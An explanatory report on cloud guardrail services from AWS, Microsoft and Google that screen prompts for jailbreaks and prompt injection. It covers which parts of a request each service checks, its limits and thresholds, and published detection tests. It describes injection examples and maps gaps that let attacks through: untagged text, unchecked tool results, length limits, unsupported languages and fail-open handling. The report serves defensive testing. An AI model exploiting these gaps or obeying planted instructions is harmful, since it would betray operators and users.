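# What guardrail services at the cloud gateway can and cannot block, and how to test them

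## What is a prompt attack, and what does a guardrail service do about it?

A guardrail service is a filter that a cloud provider runs between an application and a large language model, an AI system that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The service examines a prompt before the model receives it and returns a verdict. One of its jobs is to catch prompt attacks, which are texts written to make a model break its rules or follow someone other than its rightful user or operator. The operator, the organisation behind the application, such as a bank with a customer assistant, chooses the filter's settings but cannot see or change the model inside the filter.

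Amazon Bedrock Guardrails is part of Bedrock, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) platform for renting language models. It also covers models hosted elsewhere, according to AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations* (2024). Microsoft released its detector, Prompt Shields, for general use in September 2024. *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields GA* (Shao, 2024) describes it as protection against attacks by users and attacks in text that neither the user nor the developer wrote. Google's equivalent, Model Armor, screens prompts and responses for applications on Google's cloud or any other cloud, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*.

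### Why text can steer a language model

An application usually sends a model more than what the user typed. A bank's assistant, for example, puts the bank's own instructions first, adds the customer's message and perhaps some documents, and sends it all as one sequence of text. The model continues that sequence, and nothing in the mechanism marks some of the text as commands and the rest as material to work on. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". A token is a word or piece of a word.

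David C compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database can never interpret the data as a command. Language models have no such separation, and he thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

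The weakness exists even without an attacker. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues simulated an email client with one of Microsoft's Phi-3 models in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024). They told the model never to act on requests inside emails and asked it for a summary. One email, about a team-building event, asked its recipient to send a confirmation, and the model called the email-sending function to confirm.

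To measure the problem they built 9,160 test cases. Each has a task, a text to process, a stray question (the probe) and a "witness" word that gives away whether the model answered the probe. In one case the task is to classify the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" turns up in the output, the model has answered the question when it should only have classified it. They ran every probe twice, once among the instructions and once in the data, and computed:

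separation score = (probes answered among the instructions but not in the data) ÷ (probes answered among the instructions)

A model that always treated data as data would score 1. None of the tested models reached a high score. Careful prompting and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) either barely changed the score or made the model less useful.

Those were 2024 models. Developers have since worked on role labels, which identify whether text comes from the user or a tool, but the labels have limited effect. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer the source of a passage from how it sounds, whatever its label. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise concludes that delimiters and role labels are useful engineering but don't create a hard security boundary. Some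 researchers are trying to build that boundary into the model itself. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) rotate the numerical representation of every data token, so the same word is represented differently as data and as an instruction. They report better separation between the two without a loss of performance.

An operator who rents a model cannot change its architecture, so they have to add defences around the model. Microsoft (2025) lists Prompt Shields as the detection layer, alongside firmer system prompts (the operator's standing instructions), user consent, and fixed rules that block known ways of stealing data.

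### The kinds of prompt attack

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to do something its developer or operator forbids. For example, if a tutoring assistant's operator doesn't allow it to do students' homework, a student might ask it to play an older brother who does the homework for them. In a direct prompt injection, the user's own message tries to override the operator's instructions. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives the example of a customer who tells a banking assistant to ignore its earlier instructions, become a chef and explain how to bake a pizza.

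One message can be both a jailbreak and a prompt injection, and people use the terms loosely. Simon Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, complained that people say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. Microsoft puts both under "user prompt attacks". AWS keeps them apart and adds prompt leakage, an attempt to extract the operator's instructions or other confidential settings. One of its examples of leakage is a user who politely asks what the assistant's instructions are, so an attack can be hard to distinguish from plain curiosity.

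An indirect prompt injection sits in material the model reads, such as a document, a web page, a log or a tool result. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. The recruiter is the rightful user and may never notice the line. Microsoft calls indirect injections "document attacks". It rates them as a greater risk than direct attacks in *Safeguarding AI against jailbreaks and other prompt attacks*, because they can give outsiders access to privileged information.

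### The path of one request

When a customer sends a message to the bank's assistant, the application adds the bank's instructions and sends the call to the cloud gateway. The organisation routes its calls to language models through this gateway and applies common rules there. The gateway then passes the prompt to the guardrail service, or only the parts that the tags and length limits let through.

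AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes what happens next in Bedrock. The service runs all the bank's enabled filters in parallel to save time. If any filter intervenes, Bedrock discards the model call and sends the customer a message the bank wrote in advance. The bank then pays for the check but not for the model. If none intervenes, the model generates a response and the service checks that too. It may replace the response with the prepared message, mask personal data in it, or let it through unchanged.

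A guardrail service can flag a prompt without blocking it. AWS has a setting that detects and takes no action, Microsoft has an "annotate" mode, and Google has "inspect only", which logs the finding (if the customer has turned logging on) and lets the request continue. Google Cloud recommends starting in that mode. Prompt Shields reports "detected" and "filtered" as separate true-or-false values, so a prompt can be detected but not filtered. A tester who wants to know what the filter recognises should record "detected", because "filtered" also depends on the action the operator chose.

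The filter can sit at different points along this path. The simplest option is to build it into the provider's model endpoint, the address where an application sends its model calls. A Bedrock customer specifies the guardrail's ID and version in the model call, and a Microsoft customer attaches the guardrail to a model deployment. The provider then does both the checking and the blocking.

An operator can also call the filter as a separate service. The API described in AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) checks any text without calling a model. In June 2026, AWS announced a newer API in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*. This one only returns scores and leaves every decision to the application. AWS designed it for agents, systems in which a model works in a loop and calls tools. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API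 in your application* suggests calling it before a tool runs or after the tool returns a result.

Another company's gateway may also call Amazon's filter. agentgateway's *Bedrock Guardrails* describes applying the filter to models on Google's or Microsoft's cloud or on the customer's own machines. The gateway in API7.ai's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails* rejects a flagged request with an error before the model receives it. In LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails*, the check can run before the model call, after it, or at the same time, in which case the gateway holds the response until the check finishes. Running both at once saves time, but the model has then already processed the attack, and the gateway can only withhold the answer. Two organisations with the same Amazon filter may therefore have quite different protection, and testing the filter alone won't reveal the difference.

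### From text to score to verdict

The filter is usually a trained text classifier. Its makers collect prompts, label each one as an attack or as harmless, and adjust a model until it gives attacks high scores and harmless prompts low ones. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak guardrails by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), compares this design with two others. The first is a rule-based filter, which matches keywords or patterns. It is easy to understand and needs little computation, but new wordings get past it. (David C also warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases, because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack.) The second uses another language model to analyse the prompt, which handles more kinds of attack but needs much more computation.

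Microsoft describes Prompt Shields as a fine-tuned model. AWS says only that "underlying models" power the filters in Bedrock Guardrails and that it updates them periodically, with no action on the customer's part. A verdict can therefore change even if the customer's settings don't, and AWS advises customers to keep testing.

The filter flags any input that scores at or above a set threshold. The newer AWS interface gives each input a score between 0 and 1 for each kind of prompt attack. In a sample result from AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores*, one input scores 0.6 for jailbreak and 0.2 for prompt leakage. An application with a threshold of 0.5 would treat this input as a jailbreak, while one with a threshold of 0.7 would let it pass. AWS's *Score definitions* explains the score as how strongly the text matches the attack type, so it is not a probability or a measure of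 how sure the model is.

Ten prompts with invented scores, five attacks and five harmless, show what moving the threshold does.

| Prompt | True label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt order to drop the operator's rules | attack | 0.95 |
| Request to play a character without rules | attack | 0.85 |
| Demand for the operator's instructions | attack | 0.70 |
| Teacher's question about how a known attack works | harmless | 0.60 |
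| Override attempt inside a polite story | attack | 0.45 |
| Novelist's request for dialogue in character | harmless | 0.35 |
| Customer's request to forget the last question | harmless | 0.20 |
| Attack in an unfamiliar form | attack | 0.15 |
| Question about opening hours | harmless | 0.05 |
| Request to summarise a meeting | harmless | 0.02 |

| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Attacks missed | False alarms |
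|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.50 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.30 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.10 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

No threshold catches all five attacks without a false alarm, because the teacher's question scores higher than two of them. Only a classifier that scores all five attacks above that question could fix this.

Most customers choose a word rather than a number, and "High" has opposite meanings in Bedrock Guardrails and Model Armor. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes "High" as the strictest strength, which blocks whatever the classifier flags with low, medium or high confidence. In Model Armor, "High" is the most lenient level and flags only what the classifier marks with high confidence. An operator who copied "High" from Bedrock Guardrails to Model Armor would therefore switch from the strictest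 setting to the most lenient.

### Four rates

The detection rate is the share of attack prompts that the filter flags, and the evasion rate is the share it passes as harmless, so the two add up to 100%. In the example, they are 60% and 40% at a threshold of 0.50. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the filter flags, which is 20% in this case. Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms when traffic is heavy. At a rate of 1%, a service that checks 100,000 harmless prompts a day raises 1,000 false alarms.

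The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the whole system does what the attacker wanted. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful when both the guardrail allows the prompt and a judge finds that the model's response meets the attacker's goal. Suppose a filter set to block receives 100 attacks and passes 40, the model refuses 30 of those, and the response check stops another 4. The evasion rate is 40% and the attack success rate is 6%. If the filter were in detect-only mode, the 60 flagged attacks would also reach the model, and the attack success rate could rise while the evasion rate stayed at 40%.

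Some papers call the evasion rate the "attack success rate", which makes a filter look worse than the system around it. Wang and colleagues avoid this confusion by calling the share of attacks that get past the filter the "pass guardrail rate".

### Other filters in the same product

The same products include filters largely unrelated to prompt attacks. AWS's *Create your guardrail* lists filters for hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct, personal data, and topics and words the operator wants to keep out, along with checks on whether a response is accurate. Model Armor has a similar range and adds a scan for malicious web links.

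A harmful-content filter classifies text by its subject, while a prompt-attack filter classifies it by what it is meant to do to the model. The banking customer's pizza request is an attack even though its subject is harmless. A plainly worded question about a dangerous subject is harmful content but not an attack. A credit card number that a customer types by accident is neither, and falls under the personal-data filter.

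AWS's terms somewhat blur the line between prompt attacks and harmful content. AWS defines a jailbreak as an attempt to get harmful content out of a model, and the standard Bedrock guardrail includes "prompt attack" among its content filters. According to AWS's *Concepts*, the newer interface makes it a separate check. The distinction matters when counting blocks. If a test prompt combines an attack with a violent request, the violence filter may stop it while the prompt-attack filter passes it. A tester who records only "blocked" will then credit the wrong filter, so testers should record which filter blocked each prompt.

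## Which parts of a request does the service inspect?

A request to the bank's assistant can contain earlier turns of the conversation, retrieved documents and tool results, as well as the customer's message and the bank's instructions. None of the three guardrail services checks all of this by default. What they check depends on the interface the application uses, how the application labels the text and how long the text is.

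Microsoft offers Prompt Shields both as a standalone service and inside Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, and the two versions divide up a request differently. These were the documented rules for prompt attacks in November 2026:

| | Bedrock Guardrails | Prompt Shields | Model Armor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts checked | Text of messages; system prompt only if marked; no tool results, tool definitions or tool-call arguments | Standalone: user prompt and documents. Foundry: user input and tool responses | Any prompt, response, document or image the application or gateway submits |
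| How the customer marks them | Tags or marked blocks, depending on the interface | Standalone: separate fields. Foundry: a choice of checkpoints | Separate calls for prompts and responses |
| Length limit | No figure in AWS's guide to the filter | 10,000 characters for the user prompt; 10,000 for up to five documents together | 65,536 tokens (about 262,144 characters) of text; 4 MB per file |
| Beyond the limit | Not covered in that guide | An error and no verdict | Text: a match if the filter finds one, otherwise "skipped". Files: no scan |
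| Languages tested | Classic tier: 3. Standard tier: more than 80, counting script variants | 8 | 9 |
| Form of the verdict | Intervened or not, with an optional detailed record; scores from the newer interface | True or false for each kind of attack | Match, no match or skipped |
| Can the customer pin a version? | Only of their own settings | No such option in Microsoft's guides | Yes, until Google retires it |

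### Bedrock's tags and marked blocks

An operator's instructions can look like a prompt attack. A bank might tell the model to be a polite banking assistant, much as an attacker might tell it to be a chemistry expert. AWS has customers mark the text that came from the user so that the filter doesn't flag the operator's instructions.

In the InvokeModel interface, the application puts a tag before and after the text the guardrail should check. The application sets the tag's suffix, which can be up to 20 letters and digits long. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* recommends a new random suffix for every request, because an attacker who could predict the tag could place text outside the checked part.

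If the tags are missing, the prompt-attack filter checks nothing, but all the other filters check the whole prompt. An operator who tests the guardrail with a violent request will therefore see the violence filter block it, and may not realise that prompt attacks are getting through. Only a test with a prompt attack would reveal the problem.

Converse, the AWS interface for conversational applications, has a different default. If the application marks nothing, the guardrail checks the text of every message, according to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*. If the application marks any block of text in the messages, the guardrail checks only the marked blocks. It checks the system prompt only if the application marks that too.

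A developer who moves an application from Converse to InvokeModel without adding tags would therefore lose prompt-attack detection. In Converse, if a developer marks one suspicious document, the guardrail stops checking the customer's message unless the developer marks the message too. AWS's guide says that the guardrail skips unmarked blocks entirely, but it also says that a word filter would still check them. For prompt attacks, it's safer to assume that unmarked text goes unchecked.

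Converse can return a trace, a detailed record of the check that includes how many characters the guardrail checked. In AWS's example, an application sends a 33-character unmarked instruction and a 39-character marked request, and the trace shows that the guardrail checked 39 of the 72 characters. An operator can use this count to find out whether the guardrail is skipping text it should check.

Testers also need the trace to count blocks correctly. Converse returns "intervened" whether the guardrail blocks something or only masks personal data. The trace shows which happened, but it also contains the unmasked data, so AWS advises customers to keep it out of their ordinary logs.

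The guardrail attached to a Converse request does not check tool results, tool descriptions, or the arguments the model writes when it calls a tool, no matter which parts of the request the application marks. If an assistant opens a web page through a tool, an injection on that page reaches the model unchecked unless the application sends the page's text to the filter separately.

AWS's newer checking interface, InvokeGuardrailChecks, can do this, but its only labels are for text from the system, the user and the assistant, so the application has to submit a tool result under one of those three. The interface accepts only text, with up to ten blocks in each message.

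AWS suggests leaving some material unmarked, such as search results from trusted sources and conversation history that the guardrail has already checked. This saves time and money. But a source is trustworthy only if outsiders can't write to it. A bank could reasonably leave its own policy manual unmarked, but not a folder of customers' emails, which might contain an indirect injection.

### What Bedrock's tiers add

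Bedrock Guardrails has two tiers, Classic and Standard. Only Standard detects prompt leakage. It also has better support for code, including harmful content hidden in comments, variable names and strings, according to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*. Standard also handles variations such as typos better, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025). AWS calls Standard's protection against prompt attacks "more robust" than Classic's, but the comparison contains no detection rates, so customers have to measure the difference themselves.

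The Standard tier also uses cross-Region inference, so AWS may run the check in a region other than the one the customer chose. An operator with rules about where data may go should review the list of possible destinations before switching to this tier.

The largest documented difference between Classic and Standard is in language support. Classic covers English, French and Spanish. Standard's list for prompt attacks has more than 80 entries. AWS has tuned its models for 17 of them and only tested the models on the rest. AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* warns that guardrails are "ineffective" in unsupported languages.

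The list of supported languages also varies by filter. Zulu, Hausa and Amharic are on the Standard list for denied topics (subjects an operator wants to keep out) but not on the list for prompt attacks. The same guardrail might therefore recognise a denied topic in Zulu but miss a prompt attack written in Zulu.

Microsoft has trained and tested Prompt Shields on Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish, according to Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*. Google has tested Model Armor on the same eight languages plus Korean. Both companies say their services may work less well in other languages.

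Model Armor customers also have to turn on multi-language detection, either for each request or in the template that holds their filter settings. If the application specifies a language, Model Armor now uses it without verifying it. Until February 2026, it skipped any request whose specified and detected languages differed, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, so a labelling error could leave a prompt unchecked.

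### Prompt Shields' two fields

The standalone version of Prompt Shields has one field for the user's prompt and another for documents. *Azure Prompt Shields*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, lists retrieved documents and tool outputs as inputs for the documents field.

The separation matters because the same words can be a legitimate request from one person and an attack from another. One of Microsoft's examples of a document attack is a line telling the model to announce a security breach on the company blog. That would be an ordinary instruction if the company's press officer typed it, but whoever put it in an outside document has no right to instruct the model. An application that pastes the document into the user-prompt field discards the information about where the line came from.

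Foundry uses checkpoints instead. Its detector for user-prompt attacks runs only on user input, while the one for document attacks can run on user input and tool responses. Tool responses go unchecked unless the operator turns on the document-attack detector and selects the tool-response checkpoint.

Foundry also has an optional preview feature called Spotlighting, which is off by default. It encodes the text of documents so that the model treats them as less trustworthy than the user's prompt. The encoding doesn't detect anything, and it makes documents longer, which can push a large one over the model's input limit.

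The standalone service accepts 10,000 characters of user prompt in each call. It also accepts up to five documents totaling up to 10,000 characters, according to Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* (2024). If the text is too long, the service returns an error. Some of the names have changed since 2024. A notice on Microsoft's *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety* (2025) gives the service's new name as Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane. The limit seems to have stayed the same, since gateway makers still divide long texts to fit it.

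### Splitting a long document

A 60,000-character document, roughly 10,000 words of English, needs at least six calls to Prompt Shields. If each piece shares 1,000 characters with the next, it needs seven:

number of calls = (document length − overlap) ÷ (limit per call − overlap), rounded up

With an overlap of 1,000 characters, the number of pieces is 59,000 ÷ 9,000, or about 6.6, which rounds up to seven. Each piece after the first adds only 9,000 new characters, so six pieces would end at character 55,000.

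The overlap is meant to keep an attack whole when it falls across a cut. Suppose the document contains a hidden 400-character instruction that starts 200 characters before the end of the first piece. Without an overlap, the first two pieces each contain half of the instruction, which may not look like an attack on its own. With an overlap, the second piece starts 1,000 characters before the end of the first, so it contains the whole instruction.

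Any passage of up to 1,000 characters will appear whole in at least one piece. Longer passages can still be split, and an overlap doesn't help if the parts of an attack are far apart in the document and only make sense together.

Splitting a document also increases false alarms, because an application would normally reject the whole document if the filter flags any piece of it. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 6.8% of harmless documents split into seven pieces.

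The overlap adds comparatively little cost. Microsoft bills each submitted piece per 1,000 characters, rounded up, according to LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail*. The example document uses 60 billing units without an overlap and 66 with one.

Some gateways split long text automatically. API7's *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* describes one that sends up to 10,000 characters at a time and checks every piece. TrueFoundry's gateway sends at most 9,500 because it and Microsoft's service count characters slightly differently. An operator who relies on automatic splitting should find out whether the pieces overlap.

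### Model Armor's limits

Google Cloud has raised the limit of Model Armor's prompt-attack filter twice, and older copies of its documentation contain the previous figures. The limit was 2,000 tokens in May 2025 and rose to 10,000 on 28 July 2025. Since 25 August 2026 it has been 65,536 tokens, or about 262,144 characters at four characters per token. The 60,000-character document is about 15,000 tokens, so it now fits in one call but would have exceeded the earlier 10,000-token limit.

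If a text exceeds the filter's limit, Model Armor still reports a match when the filter recognises an attack. If the filter finds nothing, Model Armor returns "execution skipped" instead of "no match found", with a message that the text exceeded the limit. This is an improvement on June 2025, when Model Armor returned no error for such texts, although Google Cloud warned that detection became less accurate beyond the limit.

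The application still has to act on the skipped result. If it blocks only when Model Armor reports a match, it will let the over-long text through. Model Armor's real-time streaming mode, which checks text in chunks as it arrives, has no token limit.

Model Armor skips any file over 4 MB. Below that size, it can extract and check text from PDFs, plain text and CSV files, and Microsoft Word, PowerPoint and Excel documents. It doesn't check images inside those files. An injection in a scanned page could therefore get past it if the scan is stored in the PDF as an image and the model can read images.

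Google Cloud added separate image screening to Model Armor in 2026, as a preview. The preview accepts one image per request, in three formats, and works only through the US and EU multi-region endpoints. It doesn't support requests that combine text with an image. Model Armor also doesn't process audio or video, and it doesn't decode encoded text, which may reach a model that can decode it.

### Whether a version stays the same

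To compare test results over time, an operator needs to know that the filter hasn't changed. The version number in a Bedrock call fixes only the customer's settings, not the AWS models behind the filter.

Model Armor gives customers more control over filter versions. They can choose a numbered version or follow the "Stable" or "Latest" label, which moves them to a new version whenever Google reassigns it. When a new version becomes Stable, the previous one remains available for 90 days, after which Model Armor switches customers who had chosen it to the Stable version. Each response includes the number and release date of the version that produced it.

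Google released version 4 of its Model Armor filters on 18 September 2026 and updated the prompt-attack filter on 12 November without changing the version number. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* describes the November update as catching more jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections, although its *Set the filter version* says that choosing a number ensures "fixed, unchanged behavior". Two tests of version 4 could therefore produce different verdicts, so testers should record the date of each run as well as the version.

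### What the filter may never receive

Model Armor checks each prompt and response separately and keeps no conversation history, so an attacker can spread an attack over several messages that each look harmless. Bedrock's Converse interface checks earlier messages if the application hasn't marked any text, and InvokeGuardrailChecks accepts a whole conversation. But rechecking the whole conversation at every turn is expensive. For ten messages of 1,000 characters each, it means checking 55,000 characters instead of 10,000.

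A request may also refer to a file by a link or an ID, leaving the model's platform to fetch the contents. A filter at the gateway then receives the reference but not the file's contents. Model Armor can scan the first 256 links in a text for malicious addresses, but a page on a reputable site could pass that scan and still contain an injection. To cover such material, the application has to fetch it and submit the text for checking before passing it to the model.

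Sometimes the gateway fails to pass on text that the filter could have checked, even when the guardrail service is working properly. In September 2026, Kong, another gateway maker, fixed a fault that affected its guardrail plugins. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* records that the plugins had failed to extract the prompt from requests in one format.

A filter also has little or no information about what the model is allowed to do. Converse doesn't check tool descriptions, and a message in InvokeGuardrailChecks has fields for a role and text but not for the model's permissions. The line about announcing a security breach would get the same verdict whether the assistant could publish to the company blog or only summarise documents. The possible harm is very different in the two cases, so the operator has to consider permissions when deciding how to respond to a verdict.

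### When the check fails

A guardrail service can time out, return an error or reject a call because the customer has sent too many. The application or gateway then has no verdict on the prompt and must either let it through (failing open) or block it (failing closed).

API7's gateway fails closed by default when Microsoft's service returns an error or takes too long, but an operator can change this. Its example configuration allows three seconds per call, so the customer could wait up to 21 seconds if the gateway checks the seven pieces of the long document one after another.

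Heavy traffic can also cause failures. Microsoft's 2024 documentation gives a limit of 1,000 Prompt Shields requests every ten seconds, which is enough for 142 documents if each is split into seven pieces, each sent as a separate request. Model Armor's default quota is 1,200 queries a minute per project, although customers can request more.

On a busy service, even a reliable filter will fairly often fail to return a verdict. If one check in 1,000 fails and the bank handles 100,000 prompts a day, about 100 prompts a day will have no verdict. If the bank lets these prompts through (failing open), any attacks among them will reach the model unchecked. If it blocks them (failing closed), it will turn away about 100 requests a day, nearly all of them probably harmless, and a complete outage of the filter will also shut down the assistant. Long documents are more likely to be affected because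 they are checked in pieces, and each failed call leaves a piece unchecked. At the same failure rate, about 0.7% of documents split into seven pieces would have at least one unchecked piece.

How to handle a filter outage depends on what the model can do. An assistant that only answers questions about opening hours can reasonably fail open, but one that can transfer money should fail closed, or continue without its tools until the filter is working again.

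An application may also fail open by accident. Model Armor returns "execution skipped" in a normal response, so code that checks only for errors and matches will treat the prompt as harmless. Even when Model Armor reports a match, the calling service has to do the blocking.

### What AWS leaves to the customer

AWS is responsible for securing its data centres and the Bedrock service, but it leaves customers to prevent prompt injection. AWS's *Prompt injection security* compares this with its database services, where AWS secures the database and customers protect their applications against SQL injection.

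The comparison explains who is responsible but understates the difficulty, because language models have no equivalent of the standard remedy for SQL injection. Validating input and removing or escaping special characters, as AWS advises, won't reliably stop an attack written in ordinary sentences.

AWS also tells customers to test their applications regularly for prompt injection and keep their software up to date. For agents, it recommends attaching a guardrail, stating clearly in the system prompt what the agent may and may not do, and turning on a preliminary step that uses a language model to check whether the user's input is safe.

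AWS's list also includes the principle of least privilege, which means giving an application only the access it needs. This helps even when an attack gets past every filter. If the bank's assistant only answers general questions, the bank can deny it access to customer accounts, so a successful injection can't make it move anyone's money.

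## How many known attacks does it catch, and how much harmless traffic does it block?

A filter can misclassify a prompt even when it receives the whole prompt. Four groups have sent ready-made prompts to cloud guardrail services and counted the errors. Detection rates ranged from 33% to 97%, and false-positive rates from zero to 15.5%. None of the groups changed its attacks in response to the filter, as a determined attacker would, so the results only show how the filters handle existing attacks.

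### The four tests

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the built-in filters of three large cloud platforms. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells competing products. The paper doesn't name the platforms, so readers can't match its figures to Bedrock Guardrails, Prompt Shields or Model Armor. Testing finished before 10 March 2025. Unit 42 used 123 attacks from JailbreakBench, a public collection of jailbreaks, and each had already worked on at least one model. It also used 1,000 harmless prompts, including photography descriptions, short factual questions, maths problems and Python code. Every content-safety and prompt-attack filter was on at its strictest setting, so the content-safety filters may have blocked attacks that the prompt-attack filter missed.

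Palit and Woods of the University of Edinburgh identified 13 security products in the summer of 2024 for *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025), but could test only seven, mostly because vendors didn't give them access. Of the three cloud services, only Prompt Shields was among the seven. They assembled 379 attacks and 121 harmless prompts around four imaginary applications, including a translator and a personal-finance chatbot. They ran each prompt once alone and once with the application's system prompt in front of it. They also used a public set of attacks and harmless prompts from the company deepset.

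The other two tests come from firms that advise on AI systems or build them. *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, published by the consultancy Wavestone in November 2025, covers all three cloud services at their default settings. A third of its labelled prompts were attacks. Wavestone also ran Promptfoo, a program that automatically sends a model many kinds of jailbreak and prompt injection.

Sendín (2026), in *Inside AI Guardrails*, tested the three services and Cisco AI Defense on about 80,000 prompts in Dutch, at default or near-default settings. Cisco's product had the best overall score. Sendín works for ML6, a company that builds AI systems, and his biography lists Cisco among the organisations he has collaborated with. The collaboration doesn't invalidate the result, but an operator choosing between the products should know about it.

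| Test | Filter | Attack prompts | Harmless prompts | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | Platform 1 | 123 | 1,000 | 53% | 0.1% |
| | Platform 2 | 123 | 1,000 | 91% | 0.6% |
| | Platform 3 | 123 | 1,000 | 93% | 13.1% |
| Palit and Woods | Prompt Shields, prompt alone | 379 | 121 | 36% | 6.6% |
| | Prompt Shields, with system prompt | 379 | 121 | 48% | 7.4% |
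| Wavestone, Promptfoo attacks | All three services | Many | None | 95–97% | Not applicable |
| Sendín | Bedrock Guardrails | About 30,000 | About 50,000 | 33% | 6.9% |
| | Microsoft's Content Safety and Prompt Shields | About 30,000 | About 50,000 | 64% | 10.9% |
| | Model Armor | About 30,000 | About 50,000 | 85% | 15.5% |
| | Cisco AI Defense | About 30,000 | About 50,000 | 84% | 8.9% |

For its labelled prompts, Wavestone reports an F1 score above 80% for each cloud service. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks:

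F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

Microsoft's filter flagged no harmless prompts in that test, so its precision was 100%. To reach an F1 of 80%, it must have caught at least two-thirds of the attacks, well above what Palit and Woods measured.

### Which attacks get through

Most of the attacks that Unit 42 got past the filters were disguised as role-play. These made up 42 of the 51 misses analysed on Platform 1, 10 of 11 on Platform 2 and 7 of 9 on Platform 3. (Platform 1's total implies 58 misses, and Unit 42 doesn't explain the difference.) Most of the others hinted at a harmful request without stating it. Unit 42 thinks these prompts probably succeeded because the filters rely on keywords or explicit phrases, but it couldn't inspect the filters to check.

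Palit and Woods broke down the misses by how they had produced each attack. With the prompt alone, Prompt Shields missed 46% of attacks from Garak, a testing program that mostly supplied well-known jailbreaks and encoded text. It missed 73% of the handwritten attacks and 93% of those from PromptMap, another program, whose attacks included misspelled instructions and requests to fetch outside material. (Palit and Woods call these evasion rates "attack success rates".)

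Adding the system prompt helped much more with some kinds of attack than others. Misses fell to 12% for Garak's attacks, but 88% of PromptMap's still got through. In another product, the open-source filter LLM Guard, adding it raised the share of harmless prompts flagged from 12% to 36%, perhaps because an operator's instructions can look like an attack.

A filter's results can vary even more between collections. Wang and colleagues tested Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta that anyone can download. It flagged all 1,000 jailbreaks they sampled from a collection of real-world prompts, but none of 315 attack prompts in Bengali.

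Many of the attacks that evade a filter still fail. In Unit 42's analysis, only 5 of the 51 prompts missed on Platform 1 led the model to produce harmful content, and none of those missed on the other two platforms did. With the input filters switched off, the model refused 109 of the 123 attacks, even though each had worked on some model before. Because these were old attacks that the model mostly refused, the low number of successes is weak evidence of how newer attacks would perform.

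### Which harmless prompts the filters block

Code caused false alarms on all three of Unit 42's platforms. Platform 1 blocked one harmless prompt and Platform 2 blocked six, all of them requests to review code. One of the blocked prompts contained an ordinary Python script for turning a model's data into charts. Platform 3 blocked 25 code review requests, 95 maths questions, six factual questions and five questions about images.

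An overall false-positive rate can therefore be misleading for a particular application. Platform 2 blocked 0.6% of the harmless set, but all of its false alarms involved code. Its rate would be higher for a programming assistant, while a bank that never receives code might see almost no false alarms.

Guardrails can also block harmless messages because of the user's language or mood. Sendín points out that the Dutch word for "how" is spelled like an English insult, and that a customer reporting an accident to an insurer may swear out of stress. He found that the services handled explicit attacks reasonably well, and that the difficult cases depended on context.

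Palit and Woods wrote 30 of their 121 harmless prompts using the same techniques as attacks, which makes their set harder to classify than ordinary traffic. Prompt Shields flagged eight of the 121 without the system prompt and nine with it. On deepset's public prompts, it flagged none of the harmless ones but caught only 39% of the attacks.

### Why the results don't produce a ranking

Bedrock Guardrails caught the most attacks in Wavestone's labelled set and the fewest in Sendín's. Microsoft's filters flagged no harmless prompts in Wavestone's test and 10.9% of them in Sendín's. Both testers used default or near-default settings, so the choice of prompts probably explains much of the difference.

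Dutch may be part of the reason. Neither Microsoft nor Google says it has tested its filter on Dutch, and Bedrock's Classic tier doesn't support it. Sendín doesn't say whether he used Classic or Standard. If he used Classic, the 33% detection rate comes from a tier that doesn't support the language and might not apply to Standard.

The results depend on the settings as much as on the prompts. Platforms 2 and 3 caught almost the same number of attacks, but Platform 3 blocked more than 20 times as many harmless prompts. A more lenient setting on Platform 3 might have removed most of those false alarms while letting through few additional attacks, or it might have let through many. A test at one setting can't show which. Unit 42 also says that the strictest level is commonly called "Low", which is true of Model Armor but not of Bedrock Guardrails. Because the platforms are anonymous, readers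 can't check which level Unit 42 chose on each.

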